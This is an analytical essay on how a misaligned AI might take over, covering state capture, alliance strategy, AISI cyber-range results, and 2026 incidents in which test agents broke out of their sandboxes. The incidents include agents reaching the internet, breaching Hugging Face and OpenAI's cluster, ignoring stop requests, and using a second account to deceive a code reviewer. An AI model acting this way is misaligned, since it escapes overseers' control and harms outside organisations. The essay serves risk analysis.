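An AI with a state behind it would have much better legal protection than one on rented servers. Foreign police couldn't enter, and an attack by a foreign army could start a war. Any state would provide some of this protection, so an AI could look for the weakest one. If it had an independent 2% chance of winning over the government of each of the 193 UN members, it would have a 98% chance of winning over at least one. But it would need to succeed against all nine nuclear-armed states, and even an independent 50% chance against each would give it only a 0.2% chance overall.

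An AI would gain less from a weaker state. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and an AI based in a poor country with few data centres would depend on imports that stronger states could stop. A small state with nuclear weapons would be more useful, since others would be reluctant to attack it, but its government would also be used to guarding against foreign influence. Karnofsky suggests that an AI might strike a deal with a government or threaten its leaders. A government might also protect an AI without a deal because it believed the AI was its own useful project.

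Christiano pointed out that capturing a country openly would make the danger obvious to everyone else. An AI would have good reason to leave the country's leaders in office, because a government that appeared to be making its own decisions would give much less warning.

### Winning allies

Some people might help an AI willingly. Karnofsky imagines AI systems sincerely offering people better treatment in return for help, on the grounds that AI will probably end up in charge. States might accept an AI's help for more ordinary reasons, such as wanting an advantage over a rival. The AI would then only need to be strong enough to tip the balance between them, even if it were weaker than the strongest state.

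The European conquests of the sixteenth century show how much outsiders can gain by taking sides in local conflicts. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers. When the Aztec capital fell two years later, most of the besieging army came from indigenous peoples who wanted the Aztecs defeated. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca ruler with fewer than 200 men, just after a civil war. Afonso de Albuquerque took ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with small fleets, and local allies helped him take Goa.

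These cases are weaker precedents than they first appear. Smallpox killed many of Cortés's opponents before the siege, and ships kept bringing him more men. Other expeditions failed and are less famous, so the successes make conquest look easier than it was. The peoples who sided with the Spanish had never faced such invaders, whereas governments today have plenty of warnings about AI. Still, people fought beside a newcomer who ended up ruling them because they thought a neighbour was the greater danger.

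Whether this would work for an AI depends on what it gains from each victory. In an invented example, an AI has a strength of 10 and three states have strengths of 40, 30 and 20. The AI joins the two weaker states against the strongest, then joins the weakest against the middle one. Each time, the allies add the loser's strength to their own.

| | AI | Strongest state | Middle state | Weakest state |
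|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| After the first war, allies share equally | 23 | – | 43 | 33 |
| After the second war, allies share equally | 45 | – | – | 55 |
| After the first war, AI takes 60% | 34 | – | 38 | 28 |
| After the second war, AI takes 60% | 57 | – | – | 43 |

The AI finishes behind its last ally if they split the gains equally, but ahead if it takes 60%. It might well get more than an equal share, because it can immediately run more copies of itself on captured computers, while a human government would need time to make use of new territory. The three states would have outmatched the AI by 90 to 10 if they had united at the start. To do that, each would have had to refuse the AI's help against a rival it already feared, when the AI was the weakest of the four.

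## Experiments with AI agents on weak and hardened networks

Researchers can't test whether an AI would win over a government or play rival states off against each other, but they can safely test whether it can break into computer networks by having it attack simulated ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has built several of these simulated networks, called cyber ranges, of increasing difficulty. They give some idea of how an AI's chances change as a target's defences improve, which scenario writers have had to guess.

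AISI started with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in one system to find hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved on because the puzzles were unrealistic and fairly simple, and barely represented the monitoring that a real intruder would face. They were also becoming too easy. Before April 2025 no model could solve the expert-level puzzles, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

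### Two networks without defenders

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent has to get sensitive data out of a protected database, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. (An earlier AISI paper put it at 14 hours, so the estimate is rough.)

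AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier progress had been quick but gradual. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models on the same budget of 10 million tokens. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

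Covering 22 of the 32 steps is less than half of the work when measured by expert time, because the later steps are harder. The best single run in the seven-model comparison also covered 22 steps, and AISI estimated that these would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for all 32. That averages about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten.

The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. Mythos Preview couldn't finish it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model, tested by May, finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5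 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance on The Last Ones, the second would still beat the first by three or more successes about 13% of the time. The first successes on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the newer version was better. AISI concluded that a model can improve noticeably between releases, so a test of one version may soon be out of date.

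In both ranges, the agent started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and it faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore said in April that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

These conditions greatly affect what a 30% success rate means. An AI that could keep trying freely at that rate would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 13 independent attempts. But suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of alerting a security team that would stop the attack at once. Even an agent that never made a mistake would finish only 19% of the time, and the team would be watching for its next attempt.

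AISI also estimates the longest cyber task, measured in human working time, that models can complete reliably. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 16 minutes at an 80% success rate. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't determine by how much, because only six of its tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The tasks are fixed, so the trend doesn't account for defenders improving.

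### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder test called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research areas. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the computers tries to block attacks automatically.

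The main difference from the earlier ranges is that AISI didn't plant a way in. It built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, second-hand, that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the agents' goal, administrator control of the research area.

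AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty.

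AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, so the people who knew the network best badly misjudged how long it would hold. AISI also reported that the two Astra models worked as researchers might, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools. It hadn't seen this on its earlier ranges.

The jump from no successes to only successes suggests that Zero Energy has a fairly sharp defence level, which makes calculation easier but gives people less warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so completed attacks gave no sign that the next generation would succeed every time. Counting the steps a model completes, as AISI does on The Last Ones, may give earlier notice.

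### The conditions of the test

AISI attached many caveats to the result, and they don't all bias it in the same direction. The right-hand column of this table gives a judgement of how each condition probably affected the models' chances.

| Condition in Zero Energy | Probable effect on the models' chances |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards | Raised |
| No person or AI investigated alerts or responded to the attack | Raised |
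| The models started with more access than AISI intended | Raised |
| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Raised |
| One of Windows's built-in protections was off, because it worked badly in the simulation | Raised |
| The goal was narrow, and the models didn't have to stay in the network afterwards | Raised |
| The network was small and had no cloud services | Unclear |
| There were no neglected old systems and no staff to make mistakes | Lowered |
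| The models had no internet access | Lowered |
| The models had limited budgets, no human help and possibly not the best supporting software | Lowered |

A misconfigured router gave the models the extra access. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach anything inside, but they could reach protected internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. The experiment therefore measured what an AI can do once past the outer defences and provides little evidence about getting past them. AISI plans to fix the error and test future models from both outside and inside those defences.

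This caveat weakens the claim that the models beat the network as designed. But AISI's review missed the error, and real organisations miss errors too, so a carefully hardened network with one accidental gap may be a fair model of most such networks, though less so of the very best, whose owners keep looking for gaps.

The missing safeguards matter a lot for criminals who use the public version of a model, which is supposed to refuse to attack networks, but they matter less for takeover. Some of these safeguards, such as software that screens requests, run on the developer's own systems, so a copy that escaped with its weights would no longer face them. A misaligned AI still running on its developer's systems might or might not face them, depending on how the company ran it.

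In November, the models attacked a network that had received no security updates since before September, a delay of at least two months. Many real organisations take longer to install updates, but the best-defended ones are much faster. AISI hasn't published a comparison with a fully updated network, so nobody outside AISI can tell how much the delay contributed.

*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI nonetheless considers the results a lower bound on what the models can do, because the new behaviour it saw suggests that they could do more. That is reasonable for this kind of test, but the models could do worse against a real company with a security team, since several of the conditions made the test easier than that.

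### Hardened networks and watched networks

Until December 2026, sceptics could say that AI agents had beaten only small, vulnerable networks in AISI's tests. That is no longer a good argument about hardened networks that nobody is watching. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

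The price matters for the argument that careless people are safe because attacking them isn't profitable. If a successful breach were worth $50,000 to a criminal (an invented figure), someone paying $168 an attempt could fail almost 300 times for every success and still break even. The criminal would also have to find the victims, get past the public model's safeguards and turn the access into money. But the skilled labour of moving through a network used to be expensive, and in this test it was cheap.

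Haigh also warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. A separate evaluation suggests that evasion may be the harder part. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on short tests of individual skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%. On evading detection it scored 52%, up from 51%. This agrees with METR's finding that agents were relatively poor at stealth.

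Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict AISI's result. The two may mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy had one protection switched off, out-of-date software and an accidental gap, and the same model might well have failed against a target without those weaknesses. If so, small lapses in maintenance make a big difference to how well an unwatched network is defended, and an organisation could become vulnerable without noticing.

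The largest gap in AISI's published range results is still active defenders, the people or software that detect an intruder and respond during the attack. Other researchers have begun to set AI attackers against AI defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes contests in which the attacking agent gets little more than the address of an entry point and has to discover the rest of the network itself.

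One series of 20 such contests used two simulated networks, both with monitoring software and AI defenders. Despite these defenses, the attackers compromised between two and twelve machines in each of the ten contests on a company network. The defenders won or forced a stalemate in all ten contests on a military network. Since both networks had active defenders, the difference probably came from how the networks were built, though two networks are too few to settle that.

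Time may matter as much as skill. A median run by either Astra model would fit into the 63 hours between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, so a firm whose only administrator reads the alerts on Monday would find out too late. A team that investigated every alert within an hour would have had several chances to intervene, even in GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. A faster model would leave defenders less time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was already about a third of its predecessor's.

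Zero Energy shows that strong security controls can't be assumed to hold by themselves. It doesn't show that an AI could defeat the strongest defenders, because large states and leading AI companies have security teams working around the clock. Much of the remaining protection depends on somebody noticing an attack and responding, and an AI could weaken that by misleading the defenders or, as Christiano fears, by being one of them.

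### Replication tests

An AI that broke into a network would still have to install itself and keep running. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, tests the separate skills this would take. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, installing them elsewhere, and staying in operation. Testers can therefore look for dangerous abilities without letting a model replicate in the real world.

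The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on 15 of the 20 groups, or on 9 if only the hardest version of each task counted. Doing well meant having more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On a single task, a model could meet that standard with a success rate of only 7% per attempt. This is a sensible standard for steps an AI could repeat unnoticed, but it overstates the model's ability on steps where one failure would expose it.

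The models could rent computers from cloud providers and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that stricter providers require and to set up copies that would reliably keep running. Like the customer checks in the scenario studies, these identity checks would limit an AI's growth more than its survival.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the best models' success rate on its replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. AISI still thought an attempt under real conditions would be unlikely to succeed. One reason for caution is that an AI would have to complete every part, and a 60% chance at each of four parts gives only about a 13% chance overall.

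These tests also predate the models that solved Zero Energy. Those models' hacking skills would probably help them copy weights out of a protected system, but passing an identity check or managing servers for months takes different skills. The replication figures are therefore a poor guide to what the newest models can do, although the obstacles found in the tests may remain.

### Attacks that nobody requested

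In all the range experiments, the AI was instructed to attack, so they measure its ability. To take over, a misaligned AI would also have to attack without being asked. AISI reported some evidence on this in September 2026, which The Next Web covered in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

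If the runs were independent, ten of them would produce at least one such attack 97% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and 48% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates come from a single test, though, and an agent doing ordinary office tasks would presumably have far fewer occasions to attack anything.

The rates count completed attacks, so a model that tried just as often but succeeded more would also score higher. They therefore don't show that GPT-6 Astra was more than four times as inclined to misbehave. Nor does an out-of-scope attack imply a wish for power, since an agent might be pursuing its assigned goal without respecting the limits. But the outcome for the target is the same, and the motive offers little reassurance to a developer that relies on instructions to keep agents within bounds.

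AISI has also published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour in one of its exercises, which tested seven models on two ranges over 122 runs. Agents in other companies' tests have broken into real organisations.

### How quickly open models catch up

The strongest models in these experiments are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private and can monitor users or cut them off. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without supervision. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

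The two ends of the range come from different kinds of test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer cyber ranges than short tasks. But the cyber ranges are closer to a real attack, which requires an agent to carry out a long sequence of steps, so the longer gap may be more relevant.

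Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones but cost much less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run cost about $1.19, against $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker looking for any one weak target might prefer seventy DeepSeek runs to one Opus run at about the same total price, provided DeepSeek had some chance of succeeding. Neither open model finished The Last Ones in AISI's tests.

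If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's April results between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its measurements are not a forecast, since they compare open models with closed ones from before the large jump in April. Developers of open models may take longer to reproduce a sudden advance than a gradual one. Haigh expects them to succeed, and says open models will probably gain abilities comparable to the Astra models' during 2027.

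The gap gives defenders a period in which the best attacking AI is available mainly through companies that can restrict its use. The next table shows what a slow organisation could do in that time if it reviewed its security once a year, on a date unrelated to AI releases. The table uses the monthly repair rates that Shaffer and Voicu reported for known software vulnerabilities.

| Length of the gap | Chance that a yearly review falls within it | Known vulnerabilities fixed at the slowest rate | Known vulnerabilities fixed at the fastest rate |
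|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33% | 24% | 72% |
| 7 months | 58% | 38% | 89% |
| 10 months | 83% | 49% | 96% |

Shortening the gap from ten months to four therefore hurts the slow organisation more in relative terms, halving the share of vulnerabilities it can fix while cutting the fast organisation's share by a quarter. Even the fast organisation has work left over, because new vulnerabilities appear in the meantime, and the table leaves these out. The table also counts only known flaws, and on Zero Energy the models had to find a route that nobody had planted.

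Haigh advises British organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, fix vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours, and disconnect old systems that nobody can update or monitor. A large bank can do most of this, but a small firm with no security staff can't fix anything within hours and might have to close if it disconnected its old systems.

Strong defenders also benefit from the gap because they can use the best closed models to look for weaknesses in their own networks before attackers have anything comparable. Nobody does this for abandoned servers, so an AI that needs only a foothold could wait until a published model can break into them.

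## Who is actually breached, by criminals and by AI agents

Criminals choose their own targets instead of having researchers choose them, as in an experiment, so records of what they steal show which victims they find worth attacking. These records can also be compared with the few cases in 2026 in which AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

### How much criminals take

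The FBI collects complaints about online crime, mostly from people in the United States. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), it received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Reported losses totaled $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Many victims never complain, so Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's totals as a lower bound. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime that year, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

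In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) give the most careful worldwide estimate of what cybercrime costs, about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion of this, businesses lose or spend on repairs another $200 billion, and the remaining $100 billion is spent on prevention. They scaled up an American survey and a British one to get the worldwide figures for individuals and businesses. They also reviewed 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and warn that security companies may inflate theirs for publicity.

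The American economy is about a quarter of the world's, so its share of the $400 billion in losses and repairs would be roughly $100 billion, reasonably close to the Consumer Federation's estimate. Some estimates for scams alone are higher. *Tracking the unseen* (UNICRI, 2026), from a United Nations crime research institute, cites more than $442 billion for 2024–25, and *'What a fool I was'* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) reports estimates upwards of $500 billion a year. The total is probably in the hundreds of billions, but nobody knows it much more precisely.

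The $200 million a year assumed earlier for METR's rogue agents would add 0.05% to $400 billion, which would be easy to miss in figures this uncertain. Lukosiute and colleagues think the data are too incomplete to reveal gradual increases caused by AI, so people are unlikely to learn from crime statistics that an AI is raising money this way.

### Many modest victims and a few rich ones

The FBI's figures show how different crimes make their money. The averages in the last column are calculated from its totals.

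| Crime reported to the FBI in 2025 | Complaints | Losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Technical support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
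| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | $20,700 |

Phishing, in which criminals send messages impersonating someone the victim trusts, accounted for 19% of complaints but only 1% of losses, though some phishing leads to other crimes that may appear under other headings. Investment fraud and business email compromise (the fraud on firms behind METR's income estimate) accounted for 10% of complaints and 56% of losses. Most of the money therefore came from tens of thousands of people and firms that each lost a substantial sum. This fits Florêncio and Herley's argument that attacks have to be profitable on average.

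Victims' wealth seems to matter as well as their weakness. People over 60 made 20% of the complaints but suffered 37% of the losses. They lost about $38,000 on average, compared with $5,000 for people in their twenties. Older people tend to have more savings, and although they may also be easier to deceive, they are unlikely to be nearly eight times easier.

The most lucrative crime, fake cryptocurrency investment, also takes a lot of labour. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to it in 2025. According to the FBI, most of these frauds are run by organised groups in Southeast Asia, which force trafficked people to hold long conversations with victims. AI could do much of that talking. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses, but victims can't always tell when AI was involved. More than half of all reported losses involved cryptocurrency,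 which makes payments harder for banks to reverse. Herley thought that such reversals protected many people.

At the average loss in the table, an AI would have to defraud about 1,600 firms a year, or four or five a day, to make $200 million from business email compromise. That is fewer than the 4,000 assumed earlier and equal to about 7% of such complaints to the FBI.

Larger organisations are more likely to report attacks. *Cybercrime Statistics 2026*, a compilation by the security company DeXpose, cites British survey figures in which 43% of businesses and 30% of charities reported a breach or attack in the previous year, with high rates among medium and large firms. Larger firms aren't necessarily easier to breach, since they also have more worth stealing and more staff who might notice an attack. A small firm that has never looked for an intruder will report none, even if it has been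 breached.

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Among critical sectors, the ten variants that victims most often reported to the FBI hit manufacturing, healthcare and government hardest. These sectors can't easily stop work, which probably makes them more likely to pay, whatever their defences. DeXpose also cites a count of 1,592 new victims of 85 extortion groups in the third quarter of 2025, an average of about three victims per group every fortnight. This suggests that the groups put considerable effort into each victim.

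The FBI's figure of $32 million greatly understates the cost of ransomware, because it normally leaves out lost business and repairs, and some victims don't state a loss. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) cites ransom payments of $814 million in 2024, about 25 times the FBI's figure. Businesses and individuals still lose far more to deception than to ransomware.

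Thieves working for North Korea have gone after much richer targets. In 2016 they tried to steal almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank, but the bank in New York that held the money stopped most of the payments, and the thieves kept about $81 million. Cryptocurrency businesses have proved easier. In 2022 the thieves took about $600 million from the network behind an online game, and its operators noticed six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw money. In February 2025 they took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, after breaching the company that supplied its wallet software. (The US government blames North Korea for all three thefts.)

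The $1.5 billion Bybit theft brought in as much as about 12,000 average business email compromises. It was still only 0.4% of the $400 billion that victims lose or spend on repairs in a year, so most criminal income comes from less wealthy victims. But an attacker who needs a particular sum can get it from one rich target, and the Bybit money would pay for METR's rogue agents for more than seven years. An AI could instead defraud 1,600 firms a year, which would take a lot of work but attract little attention, while a single huge theft would set investigators and exchanges looking for the money. North Korea's thieves can wait years to spend what they steal because a nuclear-armed state protects them, but an AI on its own would have no such protection.

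These cases also show that wealthy targets aren't always well defended. The game's network held hundreds of millions of dollars but was poorly monitored, and Bybit depended on a supplier that turned out to be easier to breach. Bangladesh's central bank was breached too, but a second bank was in a position to stop the payments.

Criminals rarely attack armies or power grids because there is little money in it. States have done much less damage than a catastrophe would require. Matthew van der Merwe's 2026 report for GovAI, a research organisation, describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A ten-thousandth of it would be about 280,000 people losing power for six hours. This record is weak evidence that grids are hard to bring down,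 because the states most able to do worse may have chosen not to.

### AI agents outside their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. The models got online anyway, looked for answers to their test questions, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

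AISI had its own incident later that month, during the 122-run exercise mentioned in the previous section. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

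| Target | Defences | Who noticed | Time to detection | What stopped the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research systems | A leading laboratory's controls, which staff had tightened in early July | OpenAI's security monitoring | 54 days after agents first got online without permission | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| Hugging Face | A technology company with AI-assisted monitoring | Hugging Face's own monitoring | At most five days | Its staff closed the way in, rebuilt machines and replaced login details |
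| The open-source project | People who checked proposed changes | A student | At most three days | The maintainer refused the code, and AISI stopped its tests |

OpenAI probably had the most resources of these defenders, yet it took by far the longest to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and getting online. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't realise how significant this was. They removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected service, but agents were online again on 8 July, the day OpenAI's timeline lists the service as rebuilt. After the attack on Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

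An AI's own developer may therefore be an easier target than its resources suggest, at least for agents it is already running. But the case doesn't show that an AI could escape for good. The agents reached outside systems but still ran on OpenAI's processors, so OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. It also locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. An agent that had copied its weights to somebody else's servers would have been much harder to stop.

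The agents did use weak targets to help attack a better-defended one, though on a small scale. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had used login details that were already public to enter four accounts on four other services, two of which helped them attack Hugging Face.

Hugging Face was breached badly but recovered quickly. Agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign that they had tampered with its public models or published software. Its security team had already stopped the intrusion when OpenAI got in touch. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked for the stolen login details to be cancelled and learned that they already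 had been.

The intrusion spread over a weekend, when many companies respond more slowly. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day. It wanted to use the best commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Strong defenders may not get a head start from closed models being better than open ones unless developers arrange access for them in advance. OpenAI arranged access for Hugging Face after the attack.

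The agents attacked for reasons that would have made no sense to a criminal. Many already had the correct answer to their question, but they expected the scoring to require more and kept going for days. OpenAI's version of the test didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. If careless people are safe only because attacking them isn't profitable, they have little protection against an attacker that misjudges what it stands to gain.

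Agents also influenced each other. One paused after recognising that an action against Hugging Face was outside its task, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists agents adopting other agents' goals among the causes of the incident. This is a small version of the revolt Christiano fears, but the agents were far from unified. Some got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop, and the agents were mostly after a test score.

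### A student and a maintainer

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent in AISI's incident targeted an open-source project because it wrongly concluded that the project would give it control of a system in its test. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the proposed code was malicious. The agent argued with him, using a second account to support the first, and Demir, who didn't know he was arguing with an AI, began to doubt himself. He then ran the code on an isolated system, asked Claude to help him assess it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the proposal.

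One sceptical reader and a maintainer who listened to him protected the project in this case. AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and an agent that needed only one success could have gone on to try other projects. However, AISI's security monitoring had independently noticed unusual traffic, and AISI ended the tests within an hour of that alert.

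Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These rates are hard to compare because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI's instructions also contributed to the incident. In some runs the agents had the wrong instructions and concluded that the task had no permitted solution, but other agents misbehaved with the right ones.

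Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, compares the incident with earlier ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April. The public therefore heard about the earliest breach about three months or more after it happened. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said of AISI's case that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough, and that AI systems need real-time oversight.

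### Missing cases

The breaches that would reveal most about strong defenders are the hardest to count. Lukosiute and colleagues leave stolen trade secrets out of their estimate, partly because a company that discovers a theft may still not know what the thieves took or how they will use it. A careful organisation may also keep an intrusion quiet or fail to detect it. Successful attacks on well-defended targets may therefore be more common than they appear.

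Breach records leave out almost all failed attacks. If criminals attack 1,000 firms and breach 30, the records will contain at most 30 cases, and nobody can work out the success rate. The records also don't show whether a strong target with no recorded breaches fought off attacks or was never attacked. AISI's exercise is unusually informative because researchers reviewed all 122 runs, including those in which nothing went wrong.

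All the AI incidents described here began in tests, which were unusually likely to provoke them. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents with easier work, or a way to give up, might have caused much less trouble. But tests are also where researchers keep detailed records and look for misbehaviour. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. This is only mildly reassuring, because its monitoring caught the July incident by watching for unusual traffic in general.

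Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the weeks in which OpenAI missed its warnings and nearly all of the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The later attack is the best evidence available on how a leading laboratory's defences perform against its own agents.

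The Hugging Face intrusion seems unlikely to have been staged, though Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected the companies of staging the incidents to show off their products. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police and published its account on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

Hugging Face could tell that its attacker was an AI system but not whose it was, until OpenAI investigated and came forward. A less attentive victim might have taken the attacker for a human criminal, and an AI running on rented servers would have no developer to come forward. AI agents could already be behind some of the intrusions that official statistics attribute to people.

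## How capability thresholds should account for uneven defence

The outcomes of the 2026 breaches depended heavily on who was defending. Developers face the same unevenness when they write capability thresholds, because a threshold describes what a model can do to a target, and the leading developers mostly don't specify who the target is.

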